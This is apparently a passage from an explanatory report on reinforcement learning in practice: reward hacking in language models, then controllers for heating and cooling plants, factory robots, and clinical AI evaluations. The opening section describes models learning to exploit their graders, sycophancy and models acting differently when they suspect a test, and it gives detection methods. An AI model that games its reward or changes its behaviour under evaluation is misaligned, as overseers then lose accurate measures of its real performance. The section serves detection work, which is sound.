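One explanation for why reward-seeking spreads in some runs is that the training tasks are varied. If a model earns rewards on 1,000 attempts at one kind of task, training may reinforce a habit specific to that task 1,000 times, as often as it could reinforce a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. If the same attempts are spread evenly across 100 kinds of task, training reinforces each specific habit only ten times but can still reinforce the general strategy on every attempt.

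*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a simplified mathematical model, where reward-seeking that is very rare at first still becomes dominant if the training is varied enough. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues develop a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They also predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

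The usual remedy for shortcuts is to add training examples where the shortcut fails. A network that predicts disease by recognising the hospital will make mistakes once the data breaks the link between the two. But a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward earns full reward on the new examples too, so training doesn't push it to change.

### Detecting reward hacking

If a team suspects that its reward favours some trait, it can compare scores with and without the trait, as OpenAI did with the goblins:

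1. Collect many responses to each prompt from training.
2. Separate those that have the trait from those that do not.
3. Subtract the average reward of the second group from that of the first, prompt by prompt.
4. Repeat this for each part of the reward and each dataset.

Comparing responses to the same prompt prevents easy prompts from distorting the result, but responses with and without goblins may still differ in other ways. Those with goblins were probably more playful in general, and the Nerdy reward was meant to favour playfulness. A stricter test changes only the trait and scores the response again, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped markers between X-rays. If replacing "goblin" with "problem" lowers the score, the reward favours the word itself.

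Tracking how often a behaviour occurs can reveal a problem before anyone knows its cause. Cursor found the excess of questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code. As with accuracy, teams should calculate these rates separately for each group or setting. Suppose a behaviour is equally common in every setting at first. If it then becomes ten times as common in a setting with 2.5% of the traffic and stays the same elsewhere, the overall rate rises by only 22.5%.

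Someone also has to choose what to count. OpenAI's first check included goblins only because a researcher happened to notice them. A team can rely less on luck by comparing how often two versions of a model use each word and tool, then having people review the largest changes.

The third safeguard is to track the real goal with a measure that isn't used in training. If the reward keeps rising while this measure stalls or falls, the model may be exploiting the reward. Cursor tests Composer on tasks from its own engineers' working sessions and scores code quality and the agent's behaviour as well as correctness. In Google's run, the exploit was visible in the features of the solutions but not in the vocabulary of the reasoning. OpenAI had no comparable measure of sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update.

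Such a measure works less well if the model can detect that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues report that when the prompt openly stated a grader's preference, some models responded as if it were a trap and followed the users' or developers' preferences instead. This problem affects evidence from ordinary use less. A measure also becomes less reliable with repeated use, as a test set does, so a team that uses one measure to choose between versions of its reward needs another for the final check.

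## Training controllers for physical plants

Engineers who want to train a controller for a heating plant by reinforcement learning can use a simulator or the plant itself. A simulator is fast and safe but never completely accurate. Learning from the plant is slow because it provides only one hour of experience per hour, and there is little room for experiments because a bad decision can leave a factory without heat. A language model, by comparison, can attempt thousands of coding tasks in an hour, and a failed attempt uses up only computing time.

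### Simulator or plant data

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) names two conditions that successful uses of deep reinforcement learning tend to share. The learner can practise at length in the target environment or an accurate simulator, and the environment changes little afterwards. One example is a program that beat champion players at the racing game Gran Turismo. It trained in the same simulated world where it later raced, so it faced no sim-to-real gap, the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on the physical system. The survey is about systems that interact with people, but many industrial plants don't meet these conditions either.

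Many real systems have no simulator, and Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) warn in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that building one can be extremely difficult. Without one, the controller has to do all its learning and experimenting on the real system. A controller that acts every five minutes collects 288 examples a day. A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real time would produce a year of such examples in about nine hours.

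Plant data also tends to be repetitive. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) explain that experiments on a real system usually have consequences, so a learner cannot explore boldly. Its data therefore covers only a small part of the possible states and actions.

### Preparing a simulated policy for the plant

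A team that chooses a simulator first has to calibrate it. Calibration adjusts the quantities nobody knows exactly, such as a boiler's efficiency or a tank's heat loss, until the simulated readings match recorded ones:

choose *θ* to minimise Σ (measured reading − simulated reading with *θ*)²

Here *θ* stands for all the unknown quantities. The team then checks the match on records it did not use for the fit.

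A small error in energy can still produce a large error in temperature. Warming a 5,000-litre water tank by one degree takes about 5.8 kilowatt-hours. If a simulator overstates a heat supply of 100 kilowatts by 5%, the simulated tank warms by almost a degree more than the real one every hour. Errors can also be missed when only total energy is compared, because an overestimate by day and an underestimate by night can cancel out.

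Randomised simulation allows for the remaining uncertainty by drawing new values for the unknown quantities in every training episode. The boiler may be 88% efficient in one episode and 94% in the next. The policy must work across the whole range, so it is usually more cautious than a policy built for one known boiler, which could run that boiler closer to its limits. Randomisation also gives little protection near or beyond the edge of the range, which may explain what happened to the most precise controller in the tokamak tests.

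Two other safeguards restrict the policy once it runs. Engineers often enforce hard limits on its actions with a mask, which gives forbidden actions a probability of zero. A fallback controller, usually the one that ran the plant before, takes over when a reading leaves its permitted range. The fallback works best on slow systems such as tanks and buildings, where it has time to correct a mistake.

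### The heating network in Darmstadt

Researchers often compare optimised controllers for industrial energy systems only in simulation, as *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues) points out. An exception is the ETA factory, a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when a learned policy ran the factory's heating network.

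Two combined heat and power units burn gas to produce heat and electricity, and a boiler produces only heat. The controller can charge or discharge one storage tank, while a second tank acts as a passive buffer between the heat producers and consumers. The water should reach 70 °C during production and 55 °C when the network only heats the building.

The policy acts every three minutes. Its state includes the temperatures at three heights in each tank, the heat and electricity demand, the current energy prices, and how long each power unit has been running, but no forecasts. The policy chooses between off and two temperature settings for each of the three heat producers, and between charging, discharging and idling for the storage tank, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible actions. A mask keeps a power unit running for at least three hours once it has started.

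The reward has roughly this form:

reward = −(electricity + gas + maintenance costs) − *w*₁ × temperature deviation − *w*₂ × starts − *w*₃ × runs that were too short − *w*₄ × early end of episode

The first group is already measured in money, so it needs no weights. The engineers had to choose the other weights relative to it, and they used the existing rule-based controller's behaviour to judge what was realistic.

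They trained the policy on simulated weeks with varied starting temperatures and different stretches of recorded demand and prices, but the simulated plant itself was the same each time. After calibration, the simulator's totals over two days were within 6% of measured electricity use and 5% of measured gas use. However, several calibrated quantities ended up at the edge of the range the engineers had allowed. This usually means the best fit lies outside the range, so the fit was probably compensating for an error in the model or the measurements.

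The engineers compared the policy with the rule-based controller over 90 simulated days and three days on the real network:

| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Plant: rules | Plant: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
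| Average run of a power unit (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the learned policy cut costs by 18% and kept the water slightly closer to its target temperature. Its only drawback was that it ran the power units for much shorter periods, which wears them out sooner. On the real plant, the policy cost 4% more than the rules, and the water fell short of its target temperature by more than three times as much. The policy's only remaining advantage was that it emitted about 1% less CO₂.

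The rule-based controller's temperature shortfall was the same in both settings, while the learned policy's rose from 0.9 to 3.5 K. Nobody had optimised the rules against this simulator, so its errors were less likely to harm their performance. The two settings also covered different periods, so the simulator's errors may not explain the whole difference.

Even in simulation, Lademann and colleagues' policy saved less money than it might have. It kept the storage tank active all the time, switching often between charging and discharging, and never used the second power unit. This steadied the temperature but did not take advantage of the hours when electricity prices were favourable. The engineers suspect that the causes were the missing forecasts, the reward weights and the discount factor. With three-minute steps there are 480 decisions in a day, so a discount factor of 0.99 would count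 savings a day ahead at 0.8% of their value, and 0.999 would count them at 62%. The engineers let a search choose the factor along with other training settings.

These explanations account for the missed savings in both settings but not for the drop in performance on the plant. Lademann and colleagues attribute that drop to imperfect transfer from the simulator, but their experiment can't show which part of the simulator was wrong.

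Three days is also a short test. If power units run for 10.8 hours on average, a single unit can complete only six or seven runs in that time. The engineers controlled the demand and the production mode, but the tanks started at different temperatures for the two controllers, which gave the one with warmer tanks an advantage. This affects the cost per kilowatt-hour less than the total reward. The cost difference of 0.3 cents could easily be due to chance, but the temperature shortfall is harder to attribute to chance.

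The policy was safe to test because the rule-based controller would take over if the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank left its permitted range, which was 45 to 85 °C during production, and hand control back once the temperature had recovered. The results include any such interventions, because an operator would experience them too.

The group's public data, *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, also contains runs with two other alternatives to fixed rules. One is model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the plant. The other is a system in which the devices bid against each other in a small market. Lademann and colleagues next want to use plant records for reinforcement learning so that they depend less on the simulator.

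### Learning from a cooling plant's own records

DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane had no accurate simulator for the two cooling plants described at the start, so their controller learned from plant data. The controller uses an ensemble of ten networks. Each network makes 25 predictions for the next 15 minutes, one for energy use and 24 for readings that have to stay within limits.

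The networks have the same design but start from different random numbers and see the data in a different order. They tend to agree about familiar situations and disagree about unfamiliar ones, so the spread of their predictions is a rough measure of uncertainty. The controller keeps an action only if

average prediction + spread ≤ limit

Suppose the supply water must stay below 7 °C and the networks predict an average of 6.6 °C for an action. The controller accepts the action if the predictions have a spread of 0.2 °C but discards it if the spread is 0.6 °C.

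The uncertainty penalty on energy works in a similar way. Suppose one action has a predicted power use of 300 kW with a spread of 5, and another has 295 kW with a spread of 20. The controller adds the spread to each prediction and picks the first action, because 305 is lower than 315. In the 5% of its decisions that serve as experiments, it subtracts the spread instead, which gives 295 and 275 and favours the second action.

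Luo and colleagues distinguish these 24 limits, which depend on predictions, from 59 limits on the actions themselves, which the controller can check directly. Facility managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some combinations of their rules left no permitted action. In other cases, the team noticed that the old controller was doing sensible things that the new one was not allowed to do, and worked with Trane to relax the rules.

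The controller also used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers (the machines that cool the water) to run. A chiller may not switch on or off more than once in two hours, so this decision requires looking much further ahead than 15 minutes. The networks chose the other settings.

The old controller took over again if the new one went too far past a limit or found no permitted action. Either company could also switch the new controller off. Unlike in Darmstadt, an operator then had to reactivate it by hand. This leaves time to find the cause but requires somebody to be available.

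### A model that ignored its own actions

The first training data was less than a year of records from the old controller, which followed fixed rules. Many settings hardly ever changed. Suppose the chilled-water setting *x* was always 6 °C, and a model predicts

energy = 2 × cooling load + *b* × *x* + *c*

Since *x* is always 6, the last two terms add up to 6*b* + *c*. A model with *b* = 0 and *c* = 60 therefore fits the records as well as one with *b* = −5 and *c* = 90. In the first model, the setting has no effect on energy, while in the second, each extra degree saves 5 units. Collecting more data under the same rules cannot show which model is right.

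Like the first model, the team's networks predicted energy well from the weather and the load, but their predictions barely changed when the settings did. This is a serious fault for a controller that chooses settings by comparing predictions. An ordinary test on held-out records would not reveal it, because those records contain the same constant settings.

Luo and colleagues found it with what they call model unit tests, named after the small automatic checks that programmers write for their code:

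1. Collect relationships that cooling experts are sure of and that the records support. For example, two chillers use more energy than one when the cooling load is about 200 tons (700 kW of heat), but less when it is 800 tons.
2. Take a recorded situation and change one setting, leaving everything else as it was.
3. Compare the change in the model's prediction with the expected change.
4. Divide the size of the error by the typical size of that effect, and average the results over all situations and relationships.

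The average became the main factor in deciding whether to release a new model, and the team accepted larger ordinary prediction errors in exchange for a better score. The tests would wrongly penalize a model for learning something the experts did not know. They are better at detecting a model that fails to account for the effects of its actions than at ranking two good models.

Two changes helped the networks learn the effects of settings. First, the team cut the number of readings from 176 to 50 and gave different groups of predictions their own inputs, so that the networks could rely less on readings that merely accompanied an action. The networks still did not learn how the number of condenser pumps affects energy use. The team then discarded the old controller's records and trained only on data from the new controller, although there was only about a tenth as much. The new controller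 had varied its settings, so the effect of the pumps could be separated from the effect of the conditions in which the old rules had switched them on.

### Drifting sensors

The plants also changed during the experiment. Dirt and mineral deposits make a chiller less efficient over months or years, and cleaning restores its efficiency at once. Temperature sensors drift too. When only one chiller is running, the sensor at its outlet and the one in the shared supply pipe should show nearly the same temperature. Their readings often differed, and the difference changed suddenly when somebody recalibrated a sensor.

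The networks learned to allow for sensor errors. In one case, the water in the supply pipe could be no warmer than 45 °F, and the chiller's own sensor read 2 °F too high compared with the pipe. The controller set the chiller to 47 °F and got 45 °F in the pipe, which saved energy without breaking the limit. But once a technician corrected the sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47 °F, above the limit. The controller retrained every day on all its data, so the few readings taken after the correction would be outnumbered by months of old ones. Giving the controller a maintenance log of such changes would be sensible.

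### Alternating days

The old and new controllers could not run the same plant at the same time, so they alternated daily for about three months at each site. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours of data after each switch because water cooled under one controller could affect the other's results.

Weather can still differ between the two sets of days, so the team compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. Invented figures show why:

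| | Old controller | New controller | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild hours | 200 kW | 170 kW | 15% |
| Hot hours | 400 kW | 384 kW | 4% |

If half of the old controller's hours are mild but 70% of the new one's are, their plain averages are 300 and 234 kW. That looks like a saving of 22%, more than the new controller achieves in any weather. Weighting the two rows by their share of all hours (60% and 40%) gives a saving of 10.6%.

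The savings of 9% and 13% come from this method, and the new controller kept to the limits about as well as the old one. The team had tuned the old controllers before the test, so the gain over a typical plant might be larger. But the tests covered the months between warm and cool weather, and the savings were smaller when it was hot and the chillers ran near full capacity, so the savings over a full year could differ.

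The test measures the whole system, including the hand-written rules, so it does not show which part produced the savings. The team ran no ablations, experiments that remove one part and measure the difference. Each version would have had to run long enough to cover a range of weather. The paper lists eight measures for the difficulties the team met, and testing them one at a time for three months each would take two years at one site. The savings also grew during the experiment. Luo and colleagues suggest that the networks may have improved with more data, that software fixes may have helped, or that autumn weather may have left more room for savings, but they could not separate these explanations.

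### The same nine difficulties

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list nine challenges that keep reinforcement learning out of real systems. Both plants met nearly all of them:

| Challenge | Darmstadt heating | Trane cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Few samples from the real system | Trained in a simulator | About 300 examples a day |
| Delayed effects | Stored heat pays off hours later | A chiller decision binds for two hours |
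| Many possible states and actions | Reduced to 81 actions | 100,000 candidates per decision |
| Limits on behaviour | Mask and fallback controller | 59 action and 24 reading limits |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Few sensors in the tanks, no forecasts | Drifting sensors, fouled equipment |
| Several goals | Weighted penalties | Energy as the reward, the rest as limits |
| Fast decisions | Every three minutes | Within one minute |
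| Learning from fixed logs | Planned | Settings hardly varied |
| Explaining decisions | Behaviour unlike the familiar rules | Fixed prediction period instead of discounting |

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also built most of these difficulties into simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and walking. When they combined several difficulties, even at mild levels, two of the best algorithms of the time failed quickly. Newer algorithms may perform better, but they can't recover information that the sensors or logs do not contain.

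The two cases differ too much to show whether simulators or plant data are better for training. The cooling team had three months at each site and a controller that kept learning, while the Darmstadt policy was tested for three days. Still, the data the cooling controller was already collecting revealed its model's errors, and daily retraining could correct them. A policy trained only in a simulator gets no such correction unless its engineers recalibrate the simulator.

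*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms. Rawat counts the Trane experiments as reinforcement learning but excludes Google's well-known earlier success in cooling its own data centres, because no public first-hand source shows that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control.

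Luo and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind and Google, write that their core algorithm is similar to the one used in the data centres. This is some evidence that the earlier controller also used reinforcement learning, but they don't describe it in enough detail to classify it. The boundary between reinforcement learning and predictive control is also blurred. A controller that predicts the next 15 minutes and picks the best action is close to predictive control with a learned model. The Trane system counts as reinforcement learning mainly because it explores deliberately and learns from its own results. Until Google publishes more, the data-centre savings are better evidence for learned prediction in cooling than for reinforcement learning.

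### Robots on factory lines

Some factories use reinforcement learning to schedule production. *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (2025) describes a plant that makes parts for elevator doors. The plant's old scheduling rules kept one production line busy and left the other idle about a third of the time. A scheduler trained offline kept the two lines busy 98.2% and 100% of the time. A simpler rule that sent parts to whichever line was free might have achieved much of this, so the result is better evidence that the old rules were poor than that the learning method is good.

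Trials of robots often leave out the hardest part of the job. In *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026) trained mobile robots in simulation to share the work of serving several machines. They then ran them on real hardware with the arms disabled, which tested navigation and coordination but not the handling of parts.

In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a robot on a complete job on a live production line. Their company, Neuromeka, makes electric motors at a factory in Pohang, South Korea, where workers used to insert three flexible cables into each motor and solder them by hand. The gap between cable and hole is only 0.3 to 0.6 mm. The robot learned the difficult movements mostly by imitation, which is supervised learning with a person's recorded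 movements as the labels. It needed less than 20 minutes of recordings per task. A conventional program set the order of steps and replayed fixed movements for the parts of the job that didn't vary.

The robot finished 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes. It completed 322 of 324 cable connections (99.4%). In both failures, the software registered the cable as fully inserted before it was. With two failures in 324 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.9%, which, at three connections per motor, would affect more than one motor in twenty.

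The robot took 159 seconds per motor, not counting safety pauses, or about 172 seconds averaged over the whole run of 108 motors. Experienced workers took 141 seconds, or about 169 when their ten-minute break every hour is included, so the speeds are nearly equal. The main benefit is that the worker can do other jobs in the meantime. Kim and colleagues estimate that this would raise the factory's output by about 5%, but they did not measure it. The robot worked without a fence. A learned monitor, which has no safety certification, slowed or stopped it when people came near.

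A Siemens project had less success with a more general method. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a robot in Erlangen, Germany, that had to pick a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and fit it into a box. The team adapted π0.5, a large model trained on many robot tasks, using about ten hours of recordings from 2,535 attempts. After roughly two weeks at the factory, the success rate "did not meet expectations". The paper does not give the rate, but its breakdown of errors implies at least 13 failures in each of the last two trials of 30 bags, a success rate of at most about 57%. In 65% of the failures, some of the bag's contents remained on top of the product. Many failures occurred because the cameras had a poor view, a problem that more training data would not have fixed.

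Kim and colleagues also tried π0.5 on their motors, with the same few minutes of data, and it did worse than their specialised controllers. But soldering cables and packing loose bags are very different jobs, and a company testing its own method has an interest in the result. The two projects also taught the robot to recover from mistakes in different ways. An imitating robot drifts into situations that no person demonstrated, because people rarely make the same errors. Neuromeka let its trained robot run until it failed and recorded a person correcting it from there. The Siemens team steered the robot into failures by hand, and later noted that these may not have matched the failures the robot reached on its own.

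## Field results in clinics and hospitals

Medicine tests new methods more formally than manufacturing does, because hospitals were comparing treatments in controlled trials long before they had neural networks. Evidence about medical software builds up in roughly these stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The model scores stored cases | Whether it can detect the disease at all | Performance at other hospitals |
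| External validation | The model scores cases from hospitals that supplied no training data | Dependence on one hospital's patients, equipment or records | Whether live data arrives complete and on time |
| Silent running | The model receives live data, but staff do not see its output | Current accuracy and the number of alarms to expect | How staff will respond |
| Prospective study | Staff use the model on new patients under a plan written in advance | Delays, rejected inputs and workload | How the same patients would have fared without it |
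| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients' care involves the model | The effect on care and health | Which part of the system caused the effect |

The stages overlap, since external validation can use stored or live cases, and many products skip some stages. In 2020, American and European rules for approving medical AI focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require better outcomes for patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

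### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Google developed a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Thailand had a use for it, with about 4.5 million diabetes patients and only 200 retina specialists. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports a test of the network on 25,326 stored photographs from the country's national screening programme. The network caught 97% of the cases that needed referral, while human graders caught 74%. It correctly cleared 96% of the cases that did not need referral, slightly below the graders' 98%.

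All of those photographs were clear enough to grade, so the test could not measure how often the system would give no result. Missing results became a serious problem in the clinics.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking images to an eye doctor in batches covering several weeks. Results typically took another week or two. The system could in principle return results within ten minutes. Nurses also hoped to learn from it and to use its results to back up their judgement with doctors, who, one nurse said, "don't believe us".

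The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its designers had set a minimum image quality to protect its accuracy, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's work. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, and they were frustrated when the system rejected images in which they could see no disease.

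Rejected images can affect a larger share of patients than the rejection rate suggests. Suppose a clinic photographs each eye once and refers the patient if the system rejects either photograph. If the system rejects 21% of photographs, the clinic will refer 21% of patients for this reason when bad photographs always come in pairs, and 38% when they occur independently. A lower quality threshold would reduce these referrals but allow more mistakes. A higher threshold would raise the measured accuracy, because the system would assess only the clearest images.

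Slow connections caused further delays. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. With two images per patient and one upload at a time, a clinic could process at most 20 to 30 patients an hour. One nurse said patients had waited since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

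These problems do not show that the network misread the images it accepted. When the system worked, nurses could refer patients with signs of disease more quickly. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) explains that Google responded to the problems by changing the study's procedure so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images together with the patient's records, and a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral. This reduced unnecessary travel but used some of the specialist time that the system was meant to save.

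### Later results from Thailand and India

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a prospective study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system gave its result during the visit, and a regional retina specialist checked every image as a safeguard. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists. Specificity was almost identical, at 95.4% for the system and 95.5% for the specialists.

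The study enrolled patients between December 2018 and March 2020, before the account of the clinics' difficulties appeared, so it does not show that Google had solved them. Nearly a third of the patients (31.5%) were referred, for ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as disease. In their commentary *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) point out that the study did not prove several supposed benefits, such as immediate results making patients more likely to attend their referral. Even if they do, the local health system may not have enough specialists to treat these patients.

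The system has had its widest documented use in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where it has screened more than 600,000 patients. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 of them, from 45 sites and more than four years of use. Three American eye doctors graded each photograph. The results are close to those from earlier tests:

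| Test | Disease counted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored American images, 2016 | Needing referral | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Stored Thai images, 2019 | Moderate or worse | 97% | 96% |
| Thai clinics, 2022 | Threatening sight | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Routine use in India, 2025 | Threatening sight | 95.9% | 94.9% |

The rows use different definitions of disease, so small differences between them mean little, but accuracy clearly did not fall sharply in the field. Under its rules, the system would have referred all 146 patients in the sample who had severe or proliferative retinopathy, though the true miss rate for such patients could still be about 2%. Of all patients with sight-threatening disease, it would have sent home 3.7%, because it missed some cases of swelling at the centre of the retina.

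Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 patients with severe disease, which is 3.7% of 600,000. But the 3.7% comes only from photographs that the doctors could grade. The 146 patients are 3.2% of the whole sample, which gives about 19,300 referrals. The true number depends on how many patients with ungradable photographs had severe disease. The study did not follow patients to find out whether they received treatment or kept their sight.

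Image quality remained a problem. The system could not grade 20.9% of the sampled photographs, about the same share as in Thailand, while the doctors could not grade 13.1%. It therefore rejected at least 351 photographs that the doctors could read, more than a third of all its rejections. Among patients over 60, it rejected 32.5% of photographs. Clinics could take up to three photographs per eye and then widen the pupils with drops, so some of these patients may have eventually had a usable image. The accuracy figures also leave out photographs on which the three doctors did not agree, and those were probably harder to grade than average.

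Google is nevertheless expanding the programme. *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* (Wang, 2025) announced a plan to support about a million free screenings in Thailand over ten years.

### A sepsis alert that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic patient records, released a sepsis alert that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. The model was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, not a deep network, but researchers found problems with its labels, timing and false alarms that a deep network could also have.

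In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation. They applied the model to the records of 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays and the model missed 1,709 of them, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. It raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Together, these figures give approximately the following table:

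| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,100 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,800 |

Epic's sepsis prediction model caught a third of sepsis cases, and about one in eight of its alerts was right. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

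Part of that gap comes from what each side counted as a success. The Michigan team discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had begun treatment. Counting such scores is a form of leakage, like predicting high blood pressure from blood-pressure drugs. The two sides also labeled sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but says its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, is too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

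Epic disputed the findings. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company's statement that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. Doctors and nurses on the wards could use a higher threshold and get fewer false alarms. Epic also argued that hospitals must tune the model before using it, and that even as configured at Michigan it would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

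The Michigan team chose a threshold within Epic's recommended range, though hospitals need to choose their own. A higher threshold would have missed more than 67% of the sepsis cases, and no threshold can change the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients. The 183 patients are 7% of the 2,552, the same share that the researchers reported as the model's contribution beyond what clinicians had noticed, so both sides seem to be describing the same patients. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find each one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each check takes and how much earlier treatment starts, which the study did not measure.

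Some hospitals got different results from Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external validations with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and each health system trains it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version raised the alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients:

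| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were right, with 60% of cases caught | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better at every site. The comparison may favour it slightly, because the study's definition of sepsis required antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests that any such bias was small.

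The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overload its staff with alerts. The Michigan evaluation also excluded the 30% of sepsis cases in which patients met the definition within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. Including them lowers the share of cases caught from 60% to about 42%, although a warning could hardly have come much earlier for those patients.

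Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version of the sepsis prediction model silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts before deciding whether to use it. For almost six months, the software scored every adult patient every 15 minutes and hid the scores from clinicians. Hiding the scores kept the alerts from influencing treatment or the labels.

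The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. With one balanced threshold, the model detected 82% of cases under the definition it was trained on, and staff would have had to assess about nine patients for each true case. When the researchers kept only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The AUC did not fall when they kept only scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures. The model may therefore still depend partly on signs that a doctor is already concerned.

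Neither evaluation shows that the new version saves lives, because one hid the scores and the other did not measure the effect on outcomes. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used the original model.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden provides the strongest evidence of the three cases. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), or to reading with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), the software was Transpara, a convolutional neural network (a type designed for images). It sent mammograms with low or intermediate risk scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two, and it helped the radiologists look for signs of cancer.

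Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report the main results:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They matter because a missed cancer has had time to grow. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial aimed to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded.

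The improvement in detection was statistically significant and did not come with more false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, ecancer reported in January 2026.

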